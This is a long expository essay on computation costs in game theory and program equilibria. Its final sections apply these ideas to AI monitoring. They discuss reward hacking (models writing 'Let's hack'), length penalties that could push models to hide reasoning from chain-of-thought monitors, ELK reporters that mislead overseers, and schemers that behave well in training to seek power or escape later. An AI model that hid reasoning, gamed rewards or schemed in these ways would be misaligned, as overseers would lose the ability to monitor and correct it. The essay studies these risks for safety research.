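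If reading the opponent's move cost even slightly more than ignoring it, both players would want to switch to always cooperating, and the equilibrium would fail. Halpern and Pass allow additional charges for computation or randomness, but only if machines as simple as tit for tat remain free.

### Sequences that look random

A similar exemption supports equilibrium in a game based on tennis. A server chooses left or right for each of ℓ serves, and the receiver may try to guess. A correct guess gives the receiver 1 and the server −1, and a wrong guess reverses these payoffs. Studies of professional matches have found that servers switch sides too often for their choices to be random.

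In Halpern and Pass's version, the server can use only a few random bits, so it stretches them into a long sequence with a pseudorandom generator. No machine below a certain size and running time can predict the generator's next bit with probability greater than 1/2 + ε. The existence of such a generator depends on unproven conjectures, such as that factoring the product of two large primes is hard.

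A receiver who guesses every serve gains at most 2ε per serve. With 100 serves and ε = 0.01, the total gain is at most 2, so a prediction machine whose computation subtracts 3 from the receiver's payoff isn't worth using. The receiver therefore doesn't guess, and the server has no reason to use extra computation for more randomness.

But if the receiver isn't guessing, the server would do just as well by always serving left. The equilibrium holds only because the generator costs the server nothing. If it had any extra cost, the server would switch to always serving left, and the receiver could then earn 100 by always guessing left. Like a threat state in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the unpredictability deters the opponent but doesn't affect the player's own payoff while the deterrent works.

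### Private information that is too costly to report

Economists who design auctions and other institutions rely on the revelation principle. Under this principle, if players reach an equilibrium by sending messages to a mediator they trust, another mediator could produce the same outcome in an equilibrium where players report their types truthfully and follow its recommendations. A designer can therefore consider only institutions in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

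Halpern and Pass show that this can fail when sending messages lowers a player's payoff. Suppose two players each have a type of 100 bits, and the types are either identical or agree in at most 9 places. Each player earns 1 for correctly saying which, but earns nothing if they send more than 10 bits.

The players can send a mediator their first 10 bits. If their types differ, they agree in at most 9 places, so at least one of those 10 bits differs. The mediator can therefore give both players the right answer. A player who sends all 100 bits gets 0 whatever the mediator does, so the players don't report their complete types in any equilibrium, even though neither wants to deceive anyone.

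### Discounting by computation time

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also posed a puzzle about factoring. Alice sends Bob a number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. If computation is free, Bob always wins. In practice, Alice should be able to win by sending a large random number, because computer scientists believe such numbers are hard to factor.

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, solve the puzzle by reducing payoffs according to computation time. Before discounting, the winner gets 2 and the loser 1. If a player's machine takes t steps, they multiply the payoff by (1 − ε)ᵗ for Alice and (1 − δ)ᵗ for Bob. The discount rates ε and δ depend on hardware as well as patience. If a payoff loses half its value in a second, the rate per step is about 10⁻⁶ on a computer that performs a million steps per second and about 10⁻¹² on one that performs a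 trillion. Fortnow and Santhanam set δ = εᶜ with c greater than 1, so Bob has the faster computer.

Letting both rates approach zero represents steady improvement in computers. Both machines receive the rates as input, so Alice can send longer numbers as computers get faster. A pair of machines is a uniform equilibrium if neither player could switch to another fixed machine and get a gain that doesn't vanish in the limit.

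The equilibria depend on how hard factoring is:

- If a fast algorithm can factor almost all the numbers from any distribution that Alice could quickly sample, and Bob's advantage c is large enough, every uniform equilibrium gives Alice 1 and Bob 2.
- If some such distribution is hard to factor, there is also a uniform equilibrium that gives Alice 2 and Bob 1. Alice sends a random number from that distribution, and Bob gives up immediately.

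Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ and δ is 10⁻¹². Alice's number in the second case has about 50,000 binary digits, and if each takes one step to write, she loses about 5% of her payoff. Bob earns 1 by giving up. To do better, he would have to factor the number within about 700 billion steps, because after that even a win is worth less than 1.

The equilibrium in which Bob wins exists even if factoring is hard. Alice sends the number 2, and Bob uses a machine that factors any number by brute force. If Alice sent a large number instead, the machine would eventually factor it and she would still lose. The delay would shrink Bob's payoff to almost nothing, but Alice never sends a large number in equilibrium, and being able to factor one doesn't slow his machine down on 2. If longer programs also reduced his payoff, he would switch to a machine that handles only 2. Fortnow and Santhanam expect Alice to bring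 about the equilibrium she prefers, since she moves first, but they leave open how to formally rule out the one in which Bob wins.

If only computation time reduces the payoffs, Bob can also make his machine as large as he likes. If he may choose a different machine for each pair of rates, he can build a table of all the numbers Alice might send, with their factors, and find an entry in roughly the time it takes to read the number. He therefore always wins when his rate is small enough compared with Alice's, however hard factoring is. For numbers of up to a million binary digits, the table could need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries. Fortnow and Santhanam consider such machines infeasible and suggest limiting machine size as well.

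Discounting can also create equilibria in games with infinitely many actions, which Halpern and Pass's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose two players each name a whole number. Whoever names the larger number wins 100, and each gets 50 if they tie. Without discounting, this game has no equilibrium, because a player can always do better by naming a larger number. Larger numbers take longer to write, and discounting reduces the payoff as time passes, so at some point winning is no longer worth the time.

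Fortnow and Santhanam prove that every two-player game with bounded payoffs and a countable set of actions has an (ε + δ)-equilibrium when payoffs are discounted for computation time. Very long computations earn almost nothing, so players lose little by cutting them off. Only finitely many machines then matter, and Nash's theorem applies. In the game of naming numbers, both players' payoffs go to zero as the discount rates do, because the players compute for so long trying to outdo each other that the discount uses up the value of the prize. If a player who names i instead earns 2ⁱ, no approximate equilibrium exists, because the payoff grows faster than the discount reduces it.

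Cryptographers often limit computation time instead of charging for it. In the computational Nash equilibrium described in *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), for example, players are restricted to polynomial-time machines and ignore negligible gains. Fortnow and Santhanam object that it is unclear why players would obey such a limit. With discounting, players limit their own computation because more of it would lower their payoffs.

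### When faster computers make a player worse off

Lower computation costs can reduce a player's payoff in equilibrium. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman 2013) gives an example in which two players receive the same large number. A player who factors it gets 1, and a player who doesn't gets 3 if the other does. If neither factors it, both lose 10.

Suppose player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number, and player 2 has a quantum computer that can factor it at no cost. Player 2 has to factor it to avoid losing 10, so player 1 gets 3. Giving player 1 a quantum computer too adds two equilibria. In one, player 1 does the factoring and gets 1. In the other, each player factors with probability 11/13 and gets 1 on average. The old equilibrium still exists, so player 1 may not be worse off, but can no longer count on getting 3.

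The ordinary computer helps player 1 because player 2 knows that player 1 can't do the computation. Seeman proves that in a constant-sum game where only one player has computation costs, reducing those costs can't hurt that player.

### Can complexity costs explain any behaviour?

In a single round of Halpern and Pass's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If a machine that defects costs 3 more than one that cooperates, cooperating becomes the best choice. Choosing costs this way can justify almost any behaviour, an objection Halpern and Pass raised when discussing switching costs. They reply that such costs are real and that predictions come from specific assumptions about cost, such as a charge for memory or randomness, rather than from the general framework.

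The charge for memory leads to testable predictions. Suppose δ is 0.9 and experiments in other games suggest that remembering the round number lowers a person's utility by 0.1. Tit for tat is then an equilibrium in games of 29 rounds or more, but not in shorter ones, where defecting in the last round is worth more than 0.1. The same charge should apply in other tasks that require people to count.

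Halpern and Pass propose a more direct test, in which players can see a counter that shows how many rounds remain. The counter would remove the need to remember the round number, so if memory costs sustain cooperation, players who can see it should defect more often near the end.

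## When other players can read the machine

In most of the games discussed so far, players respond only to one another's actions, so a player gains nothing from a machine that others can read. That changes if machines can read each other before they act. Economists and computer scientists who study this case usually call the machines programs.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the text of every submitted program and then selects an action, or probabilities for each action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose these programs. His central example is a program for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise.

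The idea is older, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) also finds this program in works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998). Howard wrote a BASIC program that could recognise a copy of itself, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) recount in *Program equilibrium*. A program can receive its own text as an input, or its author can write it to reproduce that text, a technique described in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

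With Rubinstein's payoffs, two copies of the program earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 0. Neither player needs a second round to punish the other, because a deviation is visible in the program's text before anyone acts.

Running a program costs nothing in Tennenholtz's model. Suppose instead that the exact-copy program, P, costs k to run, while always defecting is free. If both players run P, each gets 2 − k. A player who switches to always defecting gets 0, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium for any k up to 2.

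Now suppose someone rewrites P as a program P′ with the same behaviour but a lower cost, k′ < k. P′ cooperates if it reads the text of P and defects otherwise.

| Player 1's program | Player 2's program | Actions | Payoffs after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | C, C | 2 − k, 2 − k |
| P′ | P | C, D | −1 − k′, 3 − k |
| Always D | P | D, D | 0, −k |
| P′ | P′ | D, D | −k′, −k′ |

A player who switches from P to P′ saves at most 2 in running costs but loses 3 in the game. P′ still cooperates with P, but P defects because the text of P′ differs from its own. The replacement argument relies on other players' machines behaving the same way towards equivalent machines. Here they don't, so the implementation with the higher running cost can remain in equilibrium.

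The players might prefer a less costly program Q that cooperates with copies of itself. Q is not behaviourally equivalent to P, since it defects when it reads P. If P costs 1.5 and Q costs 0.5, two copies of P net 0.5 each and two copies of Q net 1.5 each. Both pairs are equilibria. If both players use P and only one switches to Q, the other's program defects and the player who switched nets −0.5. The players can therefore be stuck with the costlier program unless they switch together.

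Exact matching also doesn't reward clarity. A program can compare two texts character by character without analysing what they do, so a deliberately obscure version of P works as well as a plain one, as long as its text is visible.

Tennenholtz extends the construction to a folk theorem. Some program equilibrium yields any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. All players submit the same program text, which lists a role for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator.

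In Rubinstein's prisoner's dilemma, this restores the whole quadrilateral of payoffs that the preference for small automata had reduced to two lines. For example, if player 2 cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability 1/2, player 1 gets 2.5 on average and player 2 gets 0.5. With a running cost, however, player 2 would keep to this arrangement only if the program cost no more than 0.5.

### Time spent reading

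Comparing texts takes time, and Lance Fortnow's *Program equilibria and discounted computation time* (2009) includes that time in the payoffs. Van der Hoek and colleagues report that he models the programs as Turing machines and proves a generalised folk theorem. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes his paper as the exception in a literature that otherwise treats access to the other player's code as free.

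The discount rule that Fortnow and Santhanam use shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose payoffs shrink by one part in a million per step, and add 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma so that none is negative, since a player could otherwise reduce a loss by computing for longer. Mutual cooperation now pays 3 and mutual defection 1. If the exact-copy program needs 20,000 steps to compare the texts, cooperation is worth about 2.94 to each player. It remains better than immediate defection until the comparison takes about 1.1 million steps.

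### Reading for behaviour

Exact matching is also fragile. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to a program would make it count as a different type. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Caspar Oesterheld points out that two people who write such programs independently would have to agree on every detail of the text. Howard also considered the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so they aren't really playing a prisoner's dilemma.

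No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so the natural remedy of cooperating with any program that behaves the same way can't be implemented in general. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore study a restricted language in which programs are finite decision trees with conditions on each other's actions. Even there, checking whether a set of programs has a consistent outcome is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Some sets of programs also have more than one. If each of two programs cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent.

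*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program of this kind. The program searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

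Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will find a proof. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. By construction, the program cooperates if a short enough proof of cooperation exists. Under suitable conditions, a proof of that conditional statement can be turned into a proof of cooperation.

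When players rely on proofs about each other's programs, programs that are easy to analyse have an advantage. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Running such a program is much easier, and Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the other player, and copies the resulting action.

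When two such programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first in turn. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs (20 if ε is 0.05). The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it simulates, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with the last run corresponding to the first round.

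With Rubinstein's payoffs, an opponent that cooperates with probability p meets cooperation with probability ε + (1 − ε)p and earns

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's payoff is highest at p = 1, where it is 2. Always defecting earns only 3ε, or 0.15 if ε is 0.05. Two copies therefore form an equilibrium when simulation is free.

The method is harder to use with more players. If a program simulates two opponents, each run starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that fixes how deep the simulations go. Each program runs the others with the first part of the sequence removed, so every simulated program is closer to the end than the one that runs it. They prove a folk theorem for programs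 with this shared randomness, covering payoffs strictly above each player's punishment level. They also show that simulation-based programs without it can't attain everything that exact matching can.

### Why simulation brings the cheaper machine back

A program that responds only to how another program behaves treats all programs with the same behaviour alike. The replacement argument therefore applies again, because a player can replace a simulating program with a less complex equivalent and the other program will still cooperate.

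A running cost also undermines cooperation. Against Oesterheld's program, always cooperating earns 2 and needs no simulation. If simulation has any cost, a player would switch to always C, and the opponent could then earn 3 by defecting. The program that searches for proofs has the same weakness, because it can easily prove that a constant cooperator will cooperate. The grim machine failed in the same way in Rubinstein's model. The exact-copy program avoids the problem because it defects against always C.

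A program could instead test for the threat by also running the opponent's program against a constant defector and cooperating only if the opponent's program defects there. Always C would usually fail this test. But a player could pass it with a simple program that recognises the constant defector used in the test, defects against it and cooperates with everything else, including other defectors. A test protects an ability that adds complexity only if the simplest program that passes the test has that ability.

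Duclaux and colleagues offer a general model of what a program can detect about its opponent. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. The model reduces to ordinary program equilibrium if the distribution always puts probability 1 on the actual program, and to the original game if the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits. In their calculations for the prisoner's dilemma, more information raised both the amount of cooperation that equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common. They treat this as a possible danger because the cooperating programs may be colluding against a third party.

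This model implies that complexity costs determine the owner's choice among machines that others can't tell apart. If two programs produce the same beliefs in their readers and respond identically to everything they read, the owner chooses the one with the lower cost. Exact matching distinguishes every text, so it can keep the owner from replacing any implementation, clear or obscure, with a lower-cost one. A reader who sees only behaviour can't prevent a replacement that behaves the same way.

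### Paying to simulate another player

Kovařík and colleagues let one player decide whether to pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble share a $50,000 profit. If it defects, Bobble takes everything. Alice can also pay $7,000 to simulate the system first and trust it only if it will cooperate. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are as follows.

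| | System cooperates | System defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates it first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice walks out in every equilibrium without simulation. If she can simulate Bobble, there is also an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts without simulating with probability 1/6. Simulating then saves Alice an expected 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, which equals its cost. Defecting earns Bobble an expected $150,000 × 1/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. Compared with Alice walking out, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

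If simulation cost $1,000, Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. Cheaper simulation therefore makes the system more trustworthy without making Alice simulate more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever the simulator sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't, the information is worth exactly its price. If simulation cost more than $20,000, Alice would never simulate, because no probability of defection makes the information worth that much.

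They also prove a general result for games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could commit to an action first and the other could see it. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation in which both do better, provided that the simulated player's payoff doesn't depend on how the simulator chooses between equally good replies. But the old outcome can remain an equilibrium too, with Alice walking out because she expects Bobble to defect.

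Simulation can also do harm. In another of their examples, two people could earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them would protect the money with a four-letter password. If the other could cheaply simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money. The first person foresees this and refuses to start the business. In zero-sum games, simulation never benefits the simulated player.

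### When a readable machine is worth its cost

Suppose two machines behave identically, but one costs its owner e more because another player can read it. The owner gains B if that player trusts the machine. If the other player always refuses unreadable machines, the owner chooses the readable one when B is greater than e. If the other player discovers that a machine is unreadable only by trying to read it, and tries with probability r, the owner chooses the readable one when rB is greater than e. With B = 25 and e = 5, the other player must try more than one time in five for the owner to choose the readable machine.

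The reader must separately decide whether to check the machine. Suppose she gains G by trusting a sound machine, loses L by trusting a bad one, and thinks the machine is bad with probability q. If she would otherwise trust it, a check saves her qL on average. If she would otherwise walk out, a check gains her (1 − q)G on average. The check is worth the smaller of these two amounts, and she makes it only if it costs less than that. With Alice's payoffs, G is 25 and L is 100.

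| Probability that the machine is bad | Choice without a check | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Trust | 2 |
| 10% | Trust | 10 |
| 50% | Walk out | 12.5 |
| 90% | Walk out | 2.5 |

At a price of 7, Alice checks when the probability is between 7% and 72%. Outside that range, she already has enough reason to trust the machine or refuse it.

The two decisions are connected because a clearer machine can be cheaper to check. If Bobble's code were so tangled that a simulation cost $30,000, Alice would never pay for one, and Bobble would earn nothing. Bobble could afford to spend up to $25,000 reorganising the code to cut the cost of a simulation to $7,000, even though the system's behaviour would stay the same. Bobble would have no reason to spend anything on clarity that didn't affect Alice's decision.

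### When the displayed program is not the one that runs

All these results assume that the program others read is the one that determines the action. In Tennenholtz's model, this holds because a shared computer reads and runs the submitted programs. Kovařík and colleagues note that the assumption can fail if the other party supplies fake source code or changes the code after sharing it. A program might also detect that it is being simulated and behave differently then.

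If players can display one program and run another at no risk, the exact-copy equilibrium no longer holds. A player can display P, run a program that always plays D, and earn 3 against an opponent who runs P. Both players can do this, so neither learns anything from the displayed text, and they defect as they would in the original game. Nobody would then give up any payoff to read a program or to make one readable.

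Imperfect verification can be enough. Suppose the opponent detects a substitution with probability v and then defects. A player who displays P but runs always D earns 3(1 − v) on average, while one who really runs P nets 2 − k. Honesty is at least as good if

v ≥ (1 + k)/3.

The more the readable program P costs to run, the more reliably the opponent must catch substitutions. The opponent must catch at least one in three if P is free to run, at least one in two if it costs 0.5, and all of them if it costs 2.

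Verifying behaviour alone leaves another gap. Suppose an inspector can confirm that the machine in use gives the same answers as the displayed one, but can't see how it reaches them. The owner can then display a clear program and run a less complex equivalent. Readers of the displayed program would predict every action correctly but be wrong about how the machine computed it.

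## The argument that length and compute penalties favour opaque AI systems

Many AI language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People and other programs can read this text for signs of how a model reached its answer. But like a displayed program, the text may not match the computation that determines the answer. Generating it also takes a lot of compute, which gives developers a reason to train models to write less. Some researchers worry that such training will leave people less of the reasoning to read.

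### Reinforcement learning with a length penalty

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine how likely each token is to come next. A chain of thought is the text the model writes while working toward an answer.

In reinforcement learning, developers have the model produce many responses, give each a numerical reward, and adjust the parameters to make higher-reward responses more likely. For a maths problem, the reward can be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This reward does not depend on what the chain of thought says, so a way of reasoning becomes more common only if it leads to correct answers more often.

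Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, added a length penalty, which is a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens. In their method, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct response of L tokens earns

R = 1 − α · σ((L − m)/s).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same question. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, and α (0 ≤ α < 1) sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.2, the rewards are as follows.

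| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, one standard deviation shorter than average | 0.946 |
| Correct, average length | 0.9 |
| Correct, one standard deviation longer than average | 0.854 |
| Wrong, any length | 0 |

The formula compares each response only with others to the same question, so hard problems that need long solutions don't incur a larger penalty than easy ones. Even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one. Over many questions, however, the model can earn a higher average reward by giving up some accuracy for shorter responses. If α is 0.4, responses one standard deviation shorter than average that are correct 85% of the time earn 0.76 on average. Responses one standard deviation longer than average that are correct 90% of the time earn 0.64.

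### What carries over from machine games

If two models give the same answers, the one that writes less earns a higher reward. This is the replacement argument, with tokens as the complexity cost. It holds because nobody reads the chain of thought when calculating the reward, so informing a reader can't raise it.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to finding the model with the lowest penalty. A player in a machine game compares all permitted machines and picks the best. In training, an optimisation procedure adjusts one model in small steps, using only the responses the model produces. Arora and Zanette sampled eight responses per question and compared each one's reward with the average of the other seven. If none of the eight uses some shorter way of reasoning, they provide no direct evidence that the shorter way would earn a higher reward.

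Arora and Zanette prove that the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in an idealised case, where the model can assign any probabilities to a finite list of possible responses and the list includes a correct response to every question. The model with the highest expected reward then always answers correctly, because any correct response earns more than a wrong one. But in their experiments, training ran for only 100 steps, and the strongest penalty they tried reduced accuracy more than the others did. They suggest that the responses shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

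Details of the training procedure can also matter more than the size of the penalty. Many developers score a response by subtracting the average reward from its reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. When all the sampled responses are correct, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so the division cancels α. If the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest response gets a score of √3, whether α is 0.01 or 0.4. Arora and Zanette found that accuracy dropped sharply when they divided by the standard deviation, and they left that step out. By contrast, a player in a machine game would never give up a much larger payoff to avoid a tiny cost.

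### Written and unwritten steps

A length penalty applies to written tokens but not to the computation inside the network. The argument that it favours opaque systems starts from this difference:

1. The reward depends on the final answer and the number of tokens.
2. The network can carry out some steps of its reasoning internally, without writing them down.
3. Leaving these steps out of the text raises the reward and doesn't change the answer.
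4. Training therefore makes responses without them more likely.
5. Readers of the chain of thought then see less of the reasoning.

Suppose the penalty is a flat charge of 0.001 per token and a correct answer earns 1.

| Response | Tokens | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Short, without unnecessary steps | 250 | 90% | 0.65 |
| Short, without necessary steps | 250 | 70% | 0.45 |

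Cutting 150 tokens lowers the penalty by 0.15, so it raises the reward as long as accuracy stays above 75%. Training can therefore remove some text that helps the model answer correctly, as well as text that doesn't.

The penalty is the same whether the 150 tokens repeat an earlier calculation or explain that the model is about to break a rule. The penalty for a short remark is very small, though. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. If that takes three tokens, leaving it out reduces the penalty by 0.003. At 90% accuracy, the reward for correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.3 across responses, which is a hundred times as large. The penalty would therefore discourage long explanations much more than brief admissions.

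### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal how a model reasons. Some tasks are too hard for the model to complete without writing out steps. On other tasks, the model may write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. They warn that a length penalty could override this tendency and lead the model to leave important steps out of the text.

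Most leading language models are transformers, and this design is why they need to write out some of their reasoning. To produce a token, a transformer passes information through a fixed series of layers in one direction. Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through the tokens the model has written, so a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the text.

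Suppose a network can carry out ten successive steps for each token it produces. A calculation with 35 successive steps then needs at least three tokens before the answer. If the model used to write down all 35 steps, a length penalty could remove much of that text before accuracy suffered. The network may need to write much less than a person would need to read to follow the calculation.

Korbak and colleagues also point out that the text a model needs to write may not be understandable. A model could in principle give words private meanings, although current models tend to use language much as people do because they learned from human writing. A model could also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Some harmful actions may need so little reasoning that the model can do it without writing any of it down.

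These limits could become more serious as models improve. A network that can do more reasoning internally needs to write less, so a length penalty can remove more text without reducing accuracy. Researchers have also built models that feed their internal numerical states back into the network instead of turning them into words. Such a model could reason at length without writing anything, and a penalty on written tokens would not apply to that reasoning.

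Korbak and colleagues present all this as a risk, and they list others. Extensive training that rewards only correct answers might make the text drift away from ordinary language, even without a length penalty. Training a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable might make the text a less faithful record of how the model decides. They don't know how much of each pressure a chain of thought can withstand. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, also warn that different training procedures may make models harder to monitor.

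### Is shorter text harder to read?

*Chain-of-thought* text can be hard to use because a reader can't follow it or because it leaves something out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility (how easily a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer is in the text). A length penalty could improve legibility by removing repetition, but it could reduce coverage by removing steps. It could also harm legibility if the model saves tokens by using abbreviations and clipped sentences.

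Readers don't need some of the text that a penalty removes. When Arora and Zanette asked a model what 1 + 1 is, it wrote more than a page before answering. After training with the length penalty, it needed only a few tokens. Chen's result on inferring automata from their play gives some theoretical reason to think that cutting waste can help an observer, though his observer knows far more than someone reading a chain of thought. A short text can also be clear and still omit the main point, as with the 20-entry lookup table, which did not show that it was about prime numbers.

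Long text can also mislead, because a model may reach an answer internally and then write a plausible justification that played no part in it. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing for this by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the text may contribute little to the answer. A length penalty would tend to remove such text, because it uses tokens without improving accuracy. The remaining text would then be more likely to help produce the answer. However, the penalty would also remove a true explanation that the model didn't need to write down.

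The evidence is mixed. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that models trained with a length penalty acknowledged more often that they had relied on a hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that allowing longer text during training may limit improvements in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a relevant property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. By contrast, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that monitorability improves as models think for longer, but it compares different amounts of reasoning, so it doesn't show what happens when developers penalise length in training.

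Trying to protect readability by rewarding it would mean training the model on how its chain of thought looks, a practice Korbak and colleagues warn about. They recommend instead that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding which model to train or release. If monitorability declines during training, for example, developers might go back to an earlier version. Readability then affects which model they keep without becoming part of the reward.

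### Penalties on all computation

If developers penalised computation inside the network as well as written tokens, the model would reduce its penalty less by moving a step out of the text. But penalising internal computation would also affect what the network computes. Researchers disagree about whether this would make a system more honest, and the two main discussions rely on thought experiments and rough calculations.

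In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor is given a planned series of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form.

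The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
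- The human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The two reporters give different answers only when people can't detect the tampering. They are therefore not behaviourally equivalent, but both answer every training question correctly, so training on correct answers can't separate them. If the developers add a penalty for complexity or computation, training will favour whichever reporter has the lower penalty.

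A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, which needs only the links between the predictor's concepts and human ones, over the human simulator, which must contain a model of how people understand the world. But as the predictor grows, translation can become more complicated without any obvious limit, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, for example, the translator needs a complicated rule just to count the people in it. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe mismatches between the AI's concepts and human ones among the conditions that make the problem hard.

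**Computation time.** The human simulator has to reason through its model of human beliefs to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But this may not save time if the predictor is large. Suppose simulating the human takes 1,000 steps, and translation takes one step for every 10,000 variables in the predictor. If the predictor has a million variables, translation takes 100 steps and is faster. If it has ten trillion, translation takes a billion steps, and a time penalty favours the human simulator.

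Harder questions could restore the translator's advantage, because the human simulator would need more time to answer them. But people must also know the correct answers to the training questions. An encrypted message, for instance, would be very hard for the simulator to decipher, but the translator might not be able to read it either. Christiano and colleagues still find this approach more promising than a penalty on complexity, and leave open whether a well-chosen set of questions could make it work.

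Developers could also penalise the reporter for all the predictor's computation that it relies on. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator needs the full predicted video, because a clue might appear at the end.

Christiano and colleagues describe a thief who first alters the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been altered, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The compute penalty therefore favours a reporter that gives a false answer when the theft takes place.

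Christiano and colleagues conclude that penalties based on speed give the direct translator a meaningful advantage but don't solve the problem alone. They want methods that work in every case, so they count a method as insufficient if they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that a compute penalty doesn't guarantee honesty, but give little evidence of how often it would favour a misleading reporter.

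The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe a further counterexample, in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers for choosing a story that fits what the camera shows. Its answers depend on the predictor's state without revealing what the predictor represents. Whenever the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this reporter is too.

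### Simplicity and speed in arguments about scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well only to gain power later. A schemer might have a long-term goal that its developers didn't intend, and perform well in training so that they don't change that goal. A schemer and a model that simply pursues what the developers reward could both score highly, so which one training produces could depend on other properties.

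Simplicity may favour schemers, because many different long-term goals could motivate a model to scheme, and training has a wide range in which to find a simple one. The goal of a model that isn't scheming has to more closely match what the developers reward, and may be harder to represent.

A penalty on computation disfavours schemers, because scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to conclude that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether it has a chance to escape or take control. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it has to avoid detection. This reasoning uses computation that could otherwise go toward earning reward.

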